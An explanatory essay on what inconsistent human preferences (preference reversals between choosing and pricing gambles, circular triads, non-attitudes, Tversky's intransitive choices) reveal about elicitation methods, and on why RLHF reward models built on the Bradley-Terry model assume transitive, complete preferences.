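# What inconsistent human preferences reveal about how they were elicited

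## What is an inconsistent preference, and what might cause it?

A person's stated preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking of the options could have produced them all. Statisticians, psychologists, economists and survey researchers have collected such contradictions since at least 1940 and still disagree about what they show. The disagreement now matters in practice because AI developers train models on people's judgements of which output is better, and those judgements also contradict one another.

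The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a clear case in an experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, published in 1973. Players saw two bets, in chips worth 25 cents each. The first gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The second gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average. Players chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* reports that 87% of those who had chosen the first bet demanded more for the second. Psychologists call it a preference reversal when someone chooses one option over another but gives the other the higher price or rating.

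### Preferences and the ways of asking for them

To prefer A to B is to judge A better, or to be ready to take A when both are on offer. An observer can't see a preference directly and has to infer it from the person's answers. In *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995) distinguish preferences from answers by assuming that each observed choice reflects a true one but may be distorted by error.

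Preferences are transitive when preferring A to B and B to C always means preferring A to C. Someone with transitive preferences who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than cocoa also likes tea better than cocoa. Preferences are complete when, for every pair of options, the person either prefers one or considers them equally good. A diner with complete preferences over a menu can compare the fish with the risotto, even if they like both equally.

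That last verdict is indifference, and any small improvement to one option is enough to end it. Someone indifferent between two identical tins of soup will pick one if it becomes a penny cheaper. Two options are incomparable for a person who ranks neither above the other but doesn't consider them equally good either. Suppose someone cannot decide between a job near her parents and a better-paid job abroad, and an extra hundred euros a year on the second offer leaves her just as undecided. If she were indifferent, the extra money would have decided it, so the two jobs are incomparable for her.

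A cycle is a set of preferences or choices that runs in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A sensible-looking rule can easily produce one. For example, a flat hunter who cares about size, commute and rent, and always takes the flat that wins on two of the three, can end up with cyclic preferences.

| | Size | Commute | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | best | middle | worst |
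| Flat B | middle | worst | best |
| Flat C | worst | best | middle |

She takes A over B (bigger, shorter commute), B over C (bigger, cheaper) and C over A (shorter commute, cheaper).

An elicitation method is the procedure used to get a preference from a person. It includes the type of response requested (a choice, price, rating or ranking) and the wording and layout of the question. Theories of rational choice require equivalent elicitation methods to reveal the same ranking, an assumption called procedure invariance. Slovic adds a second requirement, that describing the same options differently should change nothing. He points out that unless both requirements hold, no one can represent a person's preferences as maximizing utility, the measure of subjective value on which economic theory rests. The casino player's answers contradict each other only if choosing and pricing measure the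 same thing.

### What reward learning takes for granted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training AI models on people's judgements. People first say which of two outputs they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each output a score. They then train the AI model to produce outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

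The link between comparisons and scores is normally the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of output A. The model sets the log-odds that A beats B equal to the difference in scores:

log [ P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

or, in terms of the probability itself,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then under the model A must beat C 88% of the time.

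This is transitivity in a strong form. For any A, B and C, the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive. Koriyama and Liang (2026) also observe in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that such a model cannot capture a pattern in which output A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each more than half the time. Single scores also presuppose completeness, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger, and no pair of scores means "incomparable".

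The Bradley-Terry model allows for contradictions in the data, since it gives the lower-scoring output some chance of winning. But it treats them as random error, which is more frequent the closer the scores are. Anyone who fits the model has in effect already assumed that this is why the preferences are inconsistent.

A reward model usually pools the judgements of many people, and Koriyama and Liang note that a single score may not summarise those judgements faithfully when they differ. Pooled preferences can also be cyclic when no individual's are, so a cycle in pooled data is not evidence that any individual has cyclic preferences. Suppose the three columns of the flat hunter's table were three people instead of three criteria. Each person would have a consistent ranking, but a majority would still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

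### What might have gone wrong

When one person's answers do conflict, there are six main candidates for the cause. Several can operate at once.

- Choice error. The person has a ranking and her answer misses it, through a slip, inattention or imprecise evaluation. Modest error rates go a long way here: someone who ranks three options and answers each question correctly nine times in ten, independently, will still produce a circle 9% of the time.
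- A method effect, meaning a systematic shift in answers that comes from the elicitation method and not from the options. Prices for gambles follow the sums at stake, while choices follow the odds. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct many preferences in the course of answering.
- A non-attitude: the person has no opinion on the matter and answers anyway.
- Change. She has learned something since, or tired of an option. Each answer was right when she gave it.
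- Incomparable options. A forced choice, which the person must answer by picking one option, extracts a pick where there is no ranking behind it, and nothing keeps one arbitrary pick in line with the next.
- Truly cyclic preferences. The flat hunter is making no mistakes in applying her rule, and she would give the same three answers tomorrow. Singh and Davidov (2024), in *The analysis of paired comparison data in the presence of cyclicality*, work with statistical models in which a fully transitive ranking is only a special case.

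Non-attitudes are opinions that people give but do not actually hold. The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 paper *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, which reported how the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side two years later, compared with the ten expected if they had answered by flipping a coin.

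Genuine changes of mind do not fit the pattern of answers over time, though they might explain that much turnover. If opinions drift, a person's answer in 1960 should resemble her answer in 1958 more than her answer in 1956. Converse found that the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers as well as the 1958 answers did. Smith's (1981) review of the debate, *Nonattitudes*, also reports Converse's argument that the totals on each side hardly moved, so thousands of changes of mind in one direction would have had to cancel out almost exactly against changes in the other.

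Converse instead proposed a "black and white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random. If 30% have fixed opinions and the other 70% repeat their answer half the time by chance, 65% of people will give the same answer twice. The model fitted one question almost perfectly. It was the most abstract of the set, about the roles of government and private enterprise in areas such as housing and electric power, and Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed their minds.

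Christopher Achen, as Smith relates, reanalysed the same interviews and concluded that the questions were more at fault than the respondents. John Pierce and Douglas Rose argued that people had stable attitudes, which the questions measured imprecisely. Converse had anticipated this objection. He found that people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the same questions. That counts against bad wording being the only cause, although people who care about a subject may also be better at making sense of a vague question about it.

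Other evidence makes it hard to abandon the idea of non-attitudes entirely. Smith cites experiments by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser in which the share of people saying "don't know" typically rose by 20 to 25 percentage points when the interviewer offered it as an answer. In a similar test on a national survey in 1978, the share rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. Smith thinks there is a continuum between having an attitude and having none, which the two sharp groups in Converse's model obscure. This seems right, and it means that researchers partly decide where to put the boundary between a non-attitude and a weakly held opinion with a high rate of choice error.

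### Why the cause matters

A remedy for one of these causes can be useless or harmful for another. Asking the same question five times and keeping the majority answer works well against slips. If each answer is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. But repetition doesn't correct a method effect, because all five answers lean the same way, and their agreement makes the analyst more confident in the wrong result. It doesn't help with a non-attitude either, because the majority of random answers is also random. A person with a non-attitude needs a "don't know" option or some information about the subject. If she has changed her mind, pooling her old and new answers describes neither her past nor her current preferences, and the analyst should probably use the recent ones. If the options are incomparable, she needs a format that lets her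 decline to rank them. If she really holds cyclic preferences, turning them into a ranking means overruling at least one of them.

A reward model fitted to plain comparisons does not distinguish these cases. If people's answers about a pair of outputs split evenly, and there is no other evidence about the pair, the model gives both outputs the same score. This happens whether people are indifferent, find the outputs incomparable, guess because they lack the knowledge to judge, or preferred one output last month and the other this month. Collecting more answers of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not show which of these explains the split.

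### Counting circular triads

In 1940, Kendall and Babington Smith published one of the earliest measures of inconsistency. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (Kułakowski, 2017) describes it as one of the most widespread.

Suppose a judge compares every pair among n options once, with no ties allowed. The three comparisons among any three options have eight possible combinations of answers. In six of them, one option beats both others and the three can be ranked in order. In the other two, each option wins once, forming a circular triad, the smallest possible cycle.

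There is no need to inspect the triads one by one, because the number of wins for each option is enough. An option with a wins stands at the top of a(a − 1)/2 orderly triads, one for every pair of options it beats. Adding these up over all the options gives the number of orderly triads, and subtracting that from the total number of triads, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6, leaves the circular ones. With aᵢ for the wins of option i, the result simplifies to

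d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ Σ aᵢ²

Kendall and Babington Smith then compared d with the largest value it can take, d_max, which is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. Their coefficient of consistence is 1 − d/d_max. It equals 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 when the answers are as circular as possible.

If five options have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins, one beats all the others, one loses to all the others, and the remaining three beat each other in a circle. The squares of the wins sum to 28, so the number of circular triads, out of ten, is d = 5 × 4 × 9/12 − 28/2 = 15 − 14 = 1. The maximum for five options is 5, so the coefficient is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Random answers make a triad circular two times in eight, so a judge who guesses should average 2.5 circular triads. Leiva, Solanas and colleagues give the general formula, n(n − 1)(n − 2)/24, in *getexpeccirc*, a software routine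 for such tables.

With only five options, a coefficient of 0.8 is weak evidence that a judge is not guessing. Of the 1,024 ways to answer the ten questions, 240 contain at most one circular triad, so random answers score 0.8 or higher 23% of the time. Larger sets are more informative. According to the tables in Iida's *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, a judge of nine options can produce 13 circular triads out of a possible 30 and still beat guessing at the 5% level. The test remains a standard tool, although *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) finds that it has limited power to detect departures from a ranking, because it checks three options at a time and does not use the wider pattern.

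A high count may suggest either that the judge is unreliable or that the options have no clear order, depending on what the researcher assumes. In sensory testing, where people compare flavours or smells, Iida explains that researchers assume the samples have an order and use the count to assess the taster's ability. In the business-decision method that Iida studies, the analyst assumes the judge is competent and uses the same count to find out whether the options have an order. Kendall and Babington Smith were aware of this ambiguity. Their explanations for a high count included differences too small for the judge to notice and a quality that does not lie along a single line. Kendall wrote in 1955 that preference may depend on several factors at once, as the flat hunter's does, and that one reason for comparing options in pairs was to allow such effects to appear.

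Their 1940 article gives the example of a dog choosing between pairs of six foods. Its fifteen choices contain five circular triads, exactly the number expected from guessing, and the coefficient is 0.375. But four of the five triads include the choice of apple over meat, and reversing that choice would raise the coefficient to 0.875. The number of triads doesn't show whether the dog had a nearly perfect ranking and one moment of distraction, or no ranking at all.

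Forbidding ties can also cause indifference to be recorded as inconsistency. Kułakowski quotes old advice that a judge who cannot decide should "toss a mental coin". If a judge does this for three options they consider exactly equal, their choices will form a circle a quarter of the time.

A low count also doesn't prove that a stable preference exists. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), which applies the coefficient to AI models acting as judges, describes a judge that draws a random ranking on each run and answers every question from it. This judge scores a perfect 1 each time, even though its rankings are unrelated from one run to the next. In the paper's experiments, three language models compared homeless households competing for housing and patients waiting in emergency departments. Llama had the best coefficient every time, but Qwen's rankings agreed most from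 run to run.

Repeating the questions therefore provides information that the count does not. Maas and colleagues ask a judge about each pair several times, commonly three or five, and let the more stable answers override the less stable ones. If a circle appears among answers that never varied, they leave it unbroken because they consider it more likely to be genuine. However, a circle caused by the method would also persist if every repetition used the same method.

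## Why do people choose one gamble but price another higher?

Nearly all research on preference reversals uses pairs of bets like the two at the Four Queens. One bet offers a good chance of a small win, the other offers a poor chance of a large one, and they are worth about the same on average. Psychologists call them the P-bet (P for probability) and the $-bet. The usual reversal is to choose the P-bet but price the $-bet higher. The opposite reversal, choosing the $-bet but pricing the P-bet higher, is much less common. This asymmetry needs explaining because carelessness alone would not obviously produce one kind of reversal more often than the other.

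### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted the effect before they found it. In earlier work they had noticed that people's choices followed the odds while their prices followed the sums at stake, so they paired bets that had better odds with bets that had larger prizes. One pair offered a 99% chance of winning $4 (and a 1% chance of losing $1) or a 33% chance of winning $16 (and a 67% chance of losing $2), with expected values of $3.95 and $3.94.

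They ran three experiments. The last two columns give the share of P-bet choices in which the person priced the $-bet higher, which is the usual reversal, and the share of $-bet choices in which the person priced the P-bet higher.

| Participants | Stakes | Price requested | Usual reversal | Opposite reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | imaginary | lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | imaginary | highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
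| 14 | real money | lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, students asked for an average of $3.56 more than expected value for the $-bets and 7 cents less than expected value for the P-bets. Buying prices in the second experiment were lower, and the $-bets were no longer grossly overpriced, but most participants still made the usual reversal more often than the opposite one.

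The third experiment had only fourteen students, but the experimenters ran it with great care. They showed each student six pairs of bets three times and, before the final round, reminded him of his earlier choices. They elicited prices with a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak had devised to reward honest pricing. The student names the lowest price he would accept for a bet, and the experimenter draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as his price, he sells at the offer. Otherwise he plays the bet. Suppose a bet is worth $4 to him and he asks for $6. If the offer is $5, he has to play the bet, though selling would have left him a dollar better off. Six of the students nevertheless reversed every time they had chosen the P-bet, and five more did so sometimes.

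In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They suspected that people reversed their preferences because the stakes were imaginary, or that winnings on early bets might change how people treated later ones. So they paid about 45 students a flat fee and paid a similar number according to the outcome of one randomly drawn decision. Real stakes did not reduce the usual reversal and, if anything, made it more common. It followed 56% of P-bet choices among the students on a flat fee and 70% among those playing for money. The rate of the opposite reversal was 11% in the flat-fee group and 13% in the other.

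Lichtenstein and Slovic had already tested whether slips could explain their own results. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the P-bet, and that everyone makes independent errors, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let a be the share of answers that favour the P-bet both times, d the share that favour the $-bet both times, b the share of usual reversals and c the share of opposite ones. The two error rates then cancel out, leaving

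p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c)

The left side cannot exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. In the first experiment a, b, c and d were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, so the right side is 0.29. The other two experiments also gave impossible values, so no pair of error rates could have produced these answers.

That rules out slips that are equally likely to favour either bet, but not errors that affect the two bets differently, a possibility later researchers examined.

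### Sorting the reversals

A reversal might also involve no mistake if the person's preferences are cyclic. Someone might prefer the $-bet to a sure $9, the $9 to the P-bet, and the P-bet to the $-bet. If she reports these preferences accurately, she will price the $-bet above $9, price the P-bet below $9 and choose the P-bet. Under regret theory, which economists proposed in 1982, such cycles are possible because people may judge an option partly by how much they would regret passing up the alternative.

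Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, found a way to tell cycles from faulty prices. They asked people to choose between two bets, to price each bet, and to choose between each bet and a sure sum of money fixed in advance. They then examined the usual reversals in which the sum fell between the person's two prices.

Suppose a woman chooses a 90% chance of $10 (the P-bet) over a 30% chance of $30 (the $-bet), but prices the P-bet at $8 and the $-bet at $12. She is then offered a choice between each bet and a sure $9. Her prices imply that she should take the $-bet over the $9 and the $9 over the P-bet, but she takes the $9 both times. Her three choices are consistent with one another, since they rank the $9 first, the P-bet second and the $-bet third. Her $8 price for the P-bet fits this ranking, but her $12 price for the $-bet is too high, because she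 turned that bet down for $9.

She could have answered the two extra questions in four ways, and each points to a different cause. The last column gives the shares that Tversky and colleagues found.

| $9 or the $-bet? | $9 or the P-bet? | Diagnosis | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $9 | overpriced the $-bet | 66% |
| $9 | P-bet | overpriced the $-bet and underpriced the P-bet | 18% |
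| $-bet | P-bet | underpriced the P-bet | 6% |
| $-bet | $9 | cycle | 10% |

Nine in ten reversals came from a disagreement between pricing and choosing, and most of those came from how people priced the $-bet. Even the remaining tenth may include some mistakes, since one wrong answer is enough to make someone's preferences look circular.

The study also addressed a technical objection to the pricing procedure. Under the Becker procedure, an honest price is the best one to name only for people who obey the independence axiom, a rule of expected utility theory on which mixing the same third prospect into two options never changes which is better. Many people break this rule, so their prices may not have been what they thought the bets were worth. Tversky and colleagues therefore paid people differently. Half the time participants played the bet they had chosen, and half the time they played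 the one they had priced higher. Only the order of the prices now affected which bet they played, and people still chose one bet while pricing the other higher.

In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) point out a drawback of this scheme. If only the order of two prices matters, people have no reason to get the levels right, so it is risky to conclude that one of the prices is too high. Loomes and Pogrebna also object that a few sums fixed in advance can miss cycles that appear only within a narrow range, which may differ from person to person. Graham Loomes had helped devise regret theory, so he had some reason to want a thorough search for the cycles.

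### Why a price follows the prize

Tversky and colleagues explained the overpricing by scale compatibility, the tendency to give an attribute more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Because a price is an amount of money, people give more weight to the amounts they could win when they price a gamble than when they choose between gambles.

The second of the 1971 experiments supports this. It used 49 pairs of bets, in which the $-bet's prize ranged from 1.3 to 100 times the P-bet's. The larger that ratio, the more people priced the $-bet higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio was almost uncorrelated with which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses affected choices but had no visible effect on prices. People chose the P-bet 73% of the time when the $-bet carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the P-bet did.

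Scale compatibility in its simplest form doesn't easily explain that last result, because losses are amounts of money too. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested more specifically that people pricing an attractive bet start from the prize and adjust down for the odds and the losses, but not by enough. A near-certain $4 needs little adjustment, but a one-in-three chance of $16 needs a lot, so people price it too high. Choosing between bets offers no such starting point. One of their participants said his assessment of the $-bet had changed when "it wasn't being compared with something".

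Reversals that involve no gamble are harder to explain by attitudes to risk. Tversky and colleagues found that people choose the smaller, earlier of two delayed payments but put a higher price on the larger, later one. In their casino study, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found reversals both for attractive bets and for bets that lose money on average.

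### Could imprecise evaluation do the same?

The main alternative explanation to a pricing bias is that people do not know exactly what a bet is worth to them, so their answers vary. That variation could be lopsided even without a bias towards the prize. Someone unsure what a 25% chance of £50 is worth can name any price up to £50 without looking foolish, but for an 80% chance of £12 the limit is £12. The price of the $-bet therefore has more room to be too high.

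Loomes and Pogrebna tested this with those two bets and 184 participants. Among many other questions, each person chose between each bet and each of eight sure sums, four times. From these choices alone, the researchers estimated the sum at which the person would pick the bet half the time, which averages out the variation. Each person also chose between the two bets directly eight times, and valued each bet four times on a slider that always started at zero, with no mention of buying or selling.

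Imprecision alone does not explain the reversals. If it did, taking the median of several valuations should have removed most of them, but when the researchers compared median slider valuations with direct choices, the 184 people produced 117 usual reversals and one opposite reversal. When the researchers instead inferred values from choices, only 13 of the same people reversed, 12 in the usual direction and one in the other.

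These reversals were clear-cut. Of the 117, 102 had chosen the P-bet all eight times, and 85 of those 102 had valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most that the P-bet could ever pay. The average value of the $-bet was £6.55 when inferred from choices and £18.32 on the slider. For the P-bet, the two figures were £8.18 and £8.87.

This also answers the worry about cycles. Loomes and Pogrebna used many sure sums and repeated choices, so they had a good chance of detecting cyclic preferences. The few reversals they found within choices more often went in the usual direction. Some of these may reflect real cycles, but there are far too few to explain the reversals that pricing produces.

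People who put a high value on one $-bet also tended to put a high value on another, with a rank correlation of 0.915. But a person's slider value for a $-bet correlated at only 0.165 with the value inferred from their own choices. People seem to value bets by one process and choose between them by another, and each process gives much the same results when repeated. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to say which process, if either, reveals the true preference. They use "overvaluation" only as shorthand for a valuation higher than the person's choices imply.

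Imprecision does play a part, though, and the time people take to choose helps show what it is. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2016) start from the well-established finding that people take longer to choose between options closer in value. They assume that choices are fairly accurate and that prices are noisy, with an upward bias for the $-bet. Because a price error can more easily flip the order of two bets that are close in value, choices that end in reversals should take longer than those that don't, and they did.

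The account also predicts, less obviously, that among people whose choices and prices agree, those who choose the $-bet should decide more slowly than those who choose the P-bet. Someone who slightly prefers the $-bet will usually price it higher too, because the pricing bias favours it. The same bias will usually lead someone who slightly prefers the P-bet to price the $-bet higher, so her answers will conflict. The consistent P-bet choices therefore come mostly from people with a clear preference, who decide quickly. The first experiment confirmed this prediction too.

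In a second experiment, the researchers had some participants rank the bets instead of pricing them. The usual reversals became rare, but the choices that still ended in one were slower than the rest. The researchers concluded that imprecision explains why reversals exist and overpricing explains why they mostly go one way. But slower choices suggest only that the P-bet's lead was smaller, and it could still have been a clear lead. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants who chose the P-bet eight times out of eight were not wavering. Students who chose the P-bet in the first of the 1971 experiments also said they preferred it about as strongly whether or not they then reversed, with average ratings on a four-point scale of 3.10 for those who did and 3.06 for those who did not.

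### Changing the scale of the answer

If people overprice the $-bet because they have to answer in money, the effect should weaken when they answer in another unit. Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, had 60 people answer some questions in money and others in probabilities. The probability questions used Becker's procedure with the roles of cash and gamble reversed. The participant held some cash and named the lowest chance of winning a given prize that she would accept in exchange for it. The computer then drew a chance at random, and she swapped only if it was higher than the one she had named.

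Suppose someone says that a 70% chance of $12 (the P-bet) is worth $7 to her and a 40% chance of $40 (the $-bet) is worth $10. If she later chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, she has reversed her preference, just as she would have with prices.

When people answered in money, usual reversals occurred in 45% of the cases where a reversal was possible, and opposite reversals in 3%. When they answered in probabilities, the figures were 17% and 10%. Collins and James then fitted economist Pavlo Blavatskyy's model of random choice to each person's answers. It did reasonably well with the probability answers, predicting 23% and 10%. For the money answers, it predicted about 20% of each kind and so missed the imbalance between them. Together, changing the unit and allowing for random variation account for most of the effect, though the model doesn't explain why the unit matters.

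When people gave probability answers, they more often broke the basic rule that the same prize is worth more with better odds, so these answers aren't necessarily better. Collins and James observe that a pricing method can reduce reversals just by matching people's choices more closely, without producing more rational answers.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a reason for the effect of the unit. They propose that a comparison is hard when it involves large trade-offs. They measure ease of comparison by dividing the difference in value between two options by the distance between them. To find the distance between two gambles, they line up each gamble's outcomes from worst to best and add up the gaps between matched outcomes. The ratio is 1 when one gamble is at least as good at every point in this ordering, and close to 0 when large advantages nearly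 cancel large disadvantages.

A P-bet with a 94% chance of $4.75 and a $-bet with a 19% chance of $23.50 are both worth about $4.47 on average. Someone who cares only about average winnings would value either bet at about 47 cents more than a sure $4.

- Against the P-bet, the $4 is better by $4 in the worst 6% of cases and worse by 75 cents in the other 94%. The distance is 0.24 + 0.71 = 0.95, and the ratio is 0.49.
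- Against the $-bet, the $4 is better by $4 in the worst 81% of cases and worse by $19.50 in the other 19%. The distance is 3.24 + 3.71 = 6.95, and the ratio is 0.07.

By this measure, the $-bet is much harder to compare with money. Shubatt and Yang argue that people who can't tell where a bet belongs on a list of prices tend to put it near the middle. The sensible prices for the $-bet run from zero to $23.50, and the middle of that range is far above what the bet is worth. The P-bet is easier to place, and any pull towards the middle would lower its price. When people choose directly between the bets, there is no list, so this pull is absent.

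The theory implies that the bias should reverse if people value the bets against a gamble that resembles the $-bet. Shubatt and Yang asked 151 people to choose between bets like these and to value each one, either in money or as a chance of winning $24. People mostly chose the safer bets, but they valued the riskier ones more highly when answering in money and the safer ones more highly when answering in probabilities. A parallel experiment with delayed payments had similar results. People tended to choose payments like $8.25 in 30 days over ones like $27 in 750 days, but put a higher present value on the later ones. The contradiction disappeared when they expressed each payment's value as a delay for receiving $27.50.

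Here too, a method that agrees with people's choices may not be accurate. Someone who cares only about average winnings should value the two bets equally. According to the theory, answering in money wrongly biases her towards the $-bet, while answering in probabilities wrongly biases her towards the P-bet.

A drift towards the middle can't be the whole explanation, however, because it should lower the price of a P-bet. Loomes and Pogrebna found that people's slider values for P-bets were higher than the values inferred from choices. For their 80% chance of £12, the middle of the range was £6 and the average slider value was £8.87. This fits better with the old idea that people start from the prize and adjust too little. But if each person simply took a habitual fraction off the prize for the risk of getting nothing, those who put high values on P-bets should also put high values on $-bets,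 and the correlation between the two in the experiment was a modest 0.28. The direction of the bias in money prices is about as well established as anything in this field, but nobody has yet described the mental process behind it in a way that fits all the results.

### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

Slovic concluded from these reversals and similar findings that people often have no stored value for a bet, so they construct one when asked, and the way of asking affects the result. Constructed preferences needn't be arbitrary. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants repeatedly valued similar bets in much the same way, so they weren't making up a new rule each time. But people can have a stable method of answering without having a stable preference, and this applies to ratings of AI outputs as well as prices for gambles.

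Charles Plott, Grether's co-author in 1979, replied in 1996 with his discovered preference hypothesis. He accepted that people answer unfamiliar questions impulsively and inconsistently. But he argued that with practice, feedback and a reason to care, they find out what they want, and their behaviour settles into a pattern that stable preferences can explain. Most experiments on reversals test people at the start of this process.

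The best evidence for Plott's view comes from markets. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, replaced the private pricing task with repeated auctions in which participants competed and saw the outcome of each round, and reversals became less common. In one type of auction, the usual lopsided pattern appeared in the first round but disappeared by the fifth.

Practice alone doesn't seem to be enough to remove the inconsistency. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants made twenty valuations, mixed in with well over a hundred choices about similar bets, and still valued the $-bet more highly than their choices implied. Feedback is one of Plott's conditions, and they received none, so this result counts against repetition alone as the remedy but not against his whole hypothesis.

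The auction results can also be explained another way. Collins and James note that auctions turn an individual judgement into a market one. A bidder who sees what others will pay might learn the going price of a $-bet and adjust her own price to match, without learning what the bet is worth to her. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to see how the same people value new bets on their own, after the market is gone. The old overpricing should return if they had only picked up a price, but not if they had discovered a preference.

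Plott's view is most plausible for things people buy repeatedly and regret overpaying for. A person who prices an unfamiliar gamble once, or answers a survey about a policy she has never considered, is like the auction bidders in round one, and Slovic's description seems more accurate for her.

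## Are cyclic choices real preferences or random error?

A tenth of the preference reversals that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman sorted by cause appeared to be cycles. Amos Tversky had looked for cycles twenty years earlier in an experiment that used only choices, and psychologists and economists have argued ever since about whether he found any. Much of the argument is about how to recognize a cyclic preference in the answers of someone who also makes mistakes and changes her mind.

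### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, built five gambles in which the prize falls a little each time the odds improve.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky drew each gamble on a card that gave the prize in figures but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Neighboring gambles differed by one twenty-fourth of the disc, which is hard to see. He expected some people to ignore this difference and take the bigger prize, choosing a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. But the chances of winning a and e differ by four times as much, so he expected the same people to notice and choose e over a, making their preferences cyclic. An employer follows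 a similar rule if she prefers the more intelligent candidate but distrusts IQ gaps of less than three points, and so hires the more experienced candidate when the scores are that close. Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder.

Not everyone follows such a rule, so Tversky screened for people who did. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates came to a first session, and he kept the eight who took the bigger prize in most of the neighbouring pairs and also took e over a. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose from each of the ten possible pairs twenty times. He mixed in other gambles so they would not remember their earlier choices.

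People who answer the same question twenty times rarely give the same answer every time, so Tversky counted someone as preferring A to B if she chose A more than half the time. He then tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that someone who chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time. Six of the eight participants violated this condition, always in the direction he had predicted, and by his test the violation was statistically significant for five of them. The first participant chose gamble a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Another participant explained that neighbouring gambles differed only slightly, "so I would pick the one with the higher payoff".

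The screening pattern became less common when Tversky changed the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 gave it with the original gambles. The number fell to 6 when he doubled the steps in probability, which made them harder to ignore, and to 8 when he shrank the steps in the prize.

Tversky proved that someone who compares options feature by feature, and takes every difference into account, can still have cyclic preferences unless her weights obey strict conditions. With three or more features, for instance, the weight of a difference has to be exactly proportional to its size. Suppose that each 25-cent step in the prize counts for one point, but a gap of k steps in the odds counts for k²/2 points, so that large gaps count for disproportionately more. The prize then outweighs the odds by 1 point to 0.5 between neighbours, but the odds outweigh the prize by 8 to 4 between a and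 e. The first participant's answers look more like this than like a sharp threshold, since he chose a gradually less often as the gap grew, from 75% of the time against b to 70% against c, 45% against d and 15% against e.

### Several rankings in one head

A person can break weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a student who meets his advisor three times a week and each time offers her two of three places to meet. She always picks the closer one. She teaches next to A on Mondays, next to B on Wednesdays and next to C on Fridays, and her rankings by distance are ABC, BCA and CAB. Over many weeks she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These are the same three rankings as in the flat hunter's table, but here they belong to one person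 on different days. A gambler might likewise feel bold in one session and careful in the next.

Regenwetter and colleagues looked for a limit that nobody could exceed just by switching among rankings. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So however someone switches, her three probabilities cannot add up to more than two:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

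This is called the triangle inequality because, rearranged, it has the same form as the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two combined. The advisor's total is exactly 2. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time would have a total of 2.1. Switching among rankings can't be the only source of that person's inconsistency, even though the choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

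Five gambles give twenty such limits. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded at least one of them, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne pointed out that Tversky had also used the wrong probability distribution to test his own criterion, which is a hypothesis made up of inequalities. With the right distribution, only one of his violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over twenty years, and fewer than 25 of the correction.

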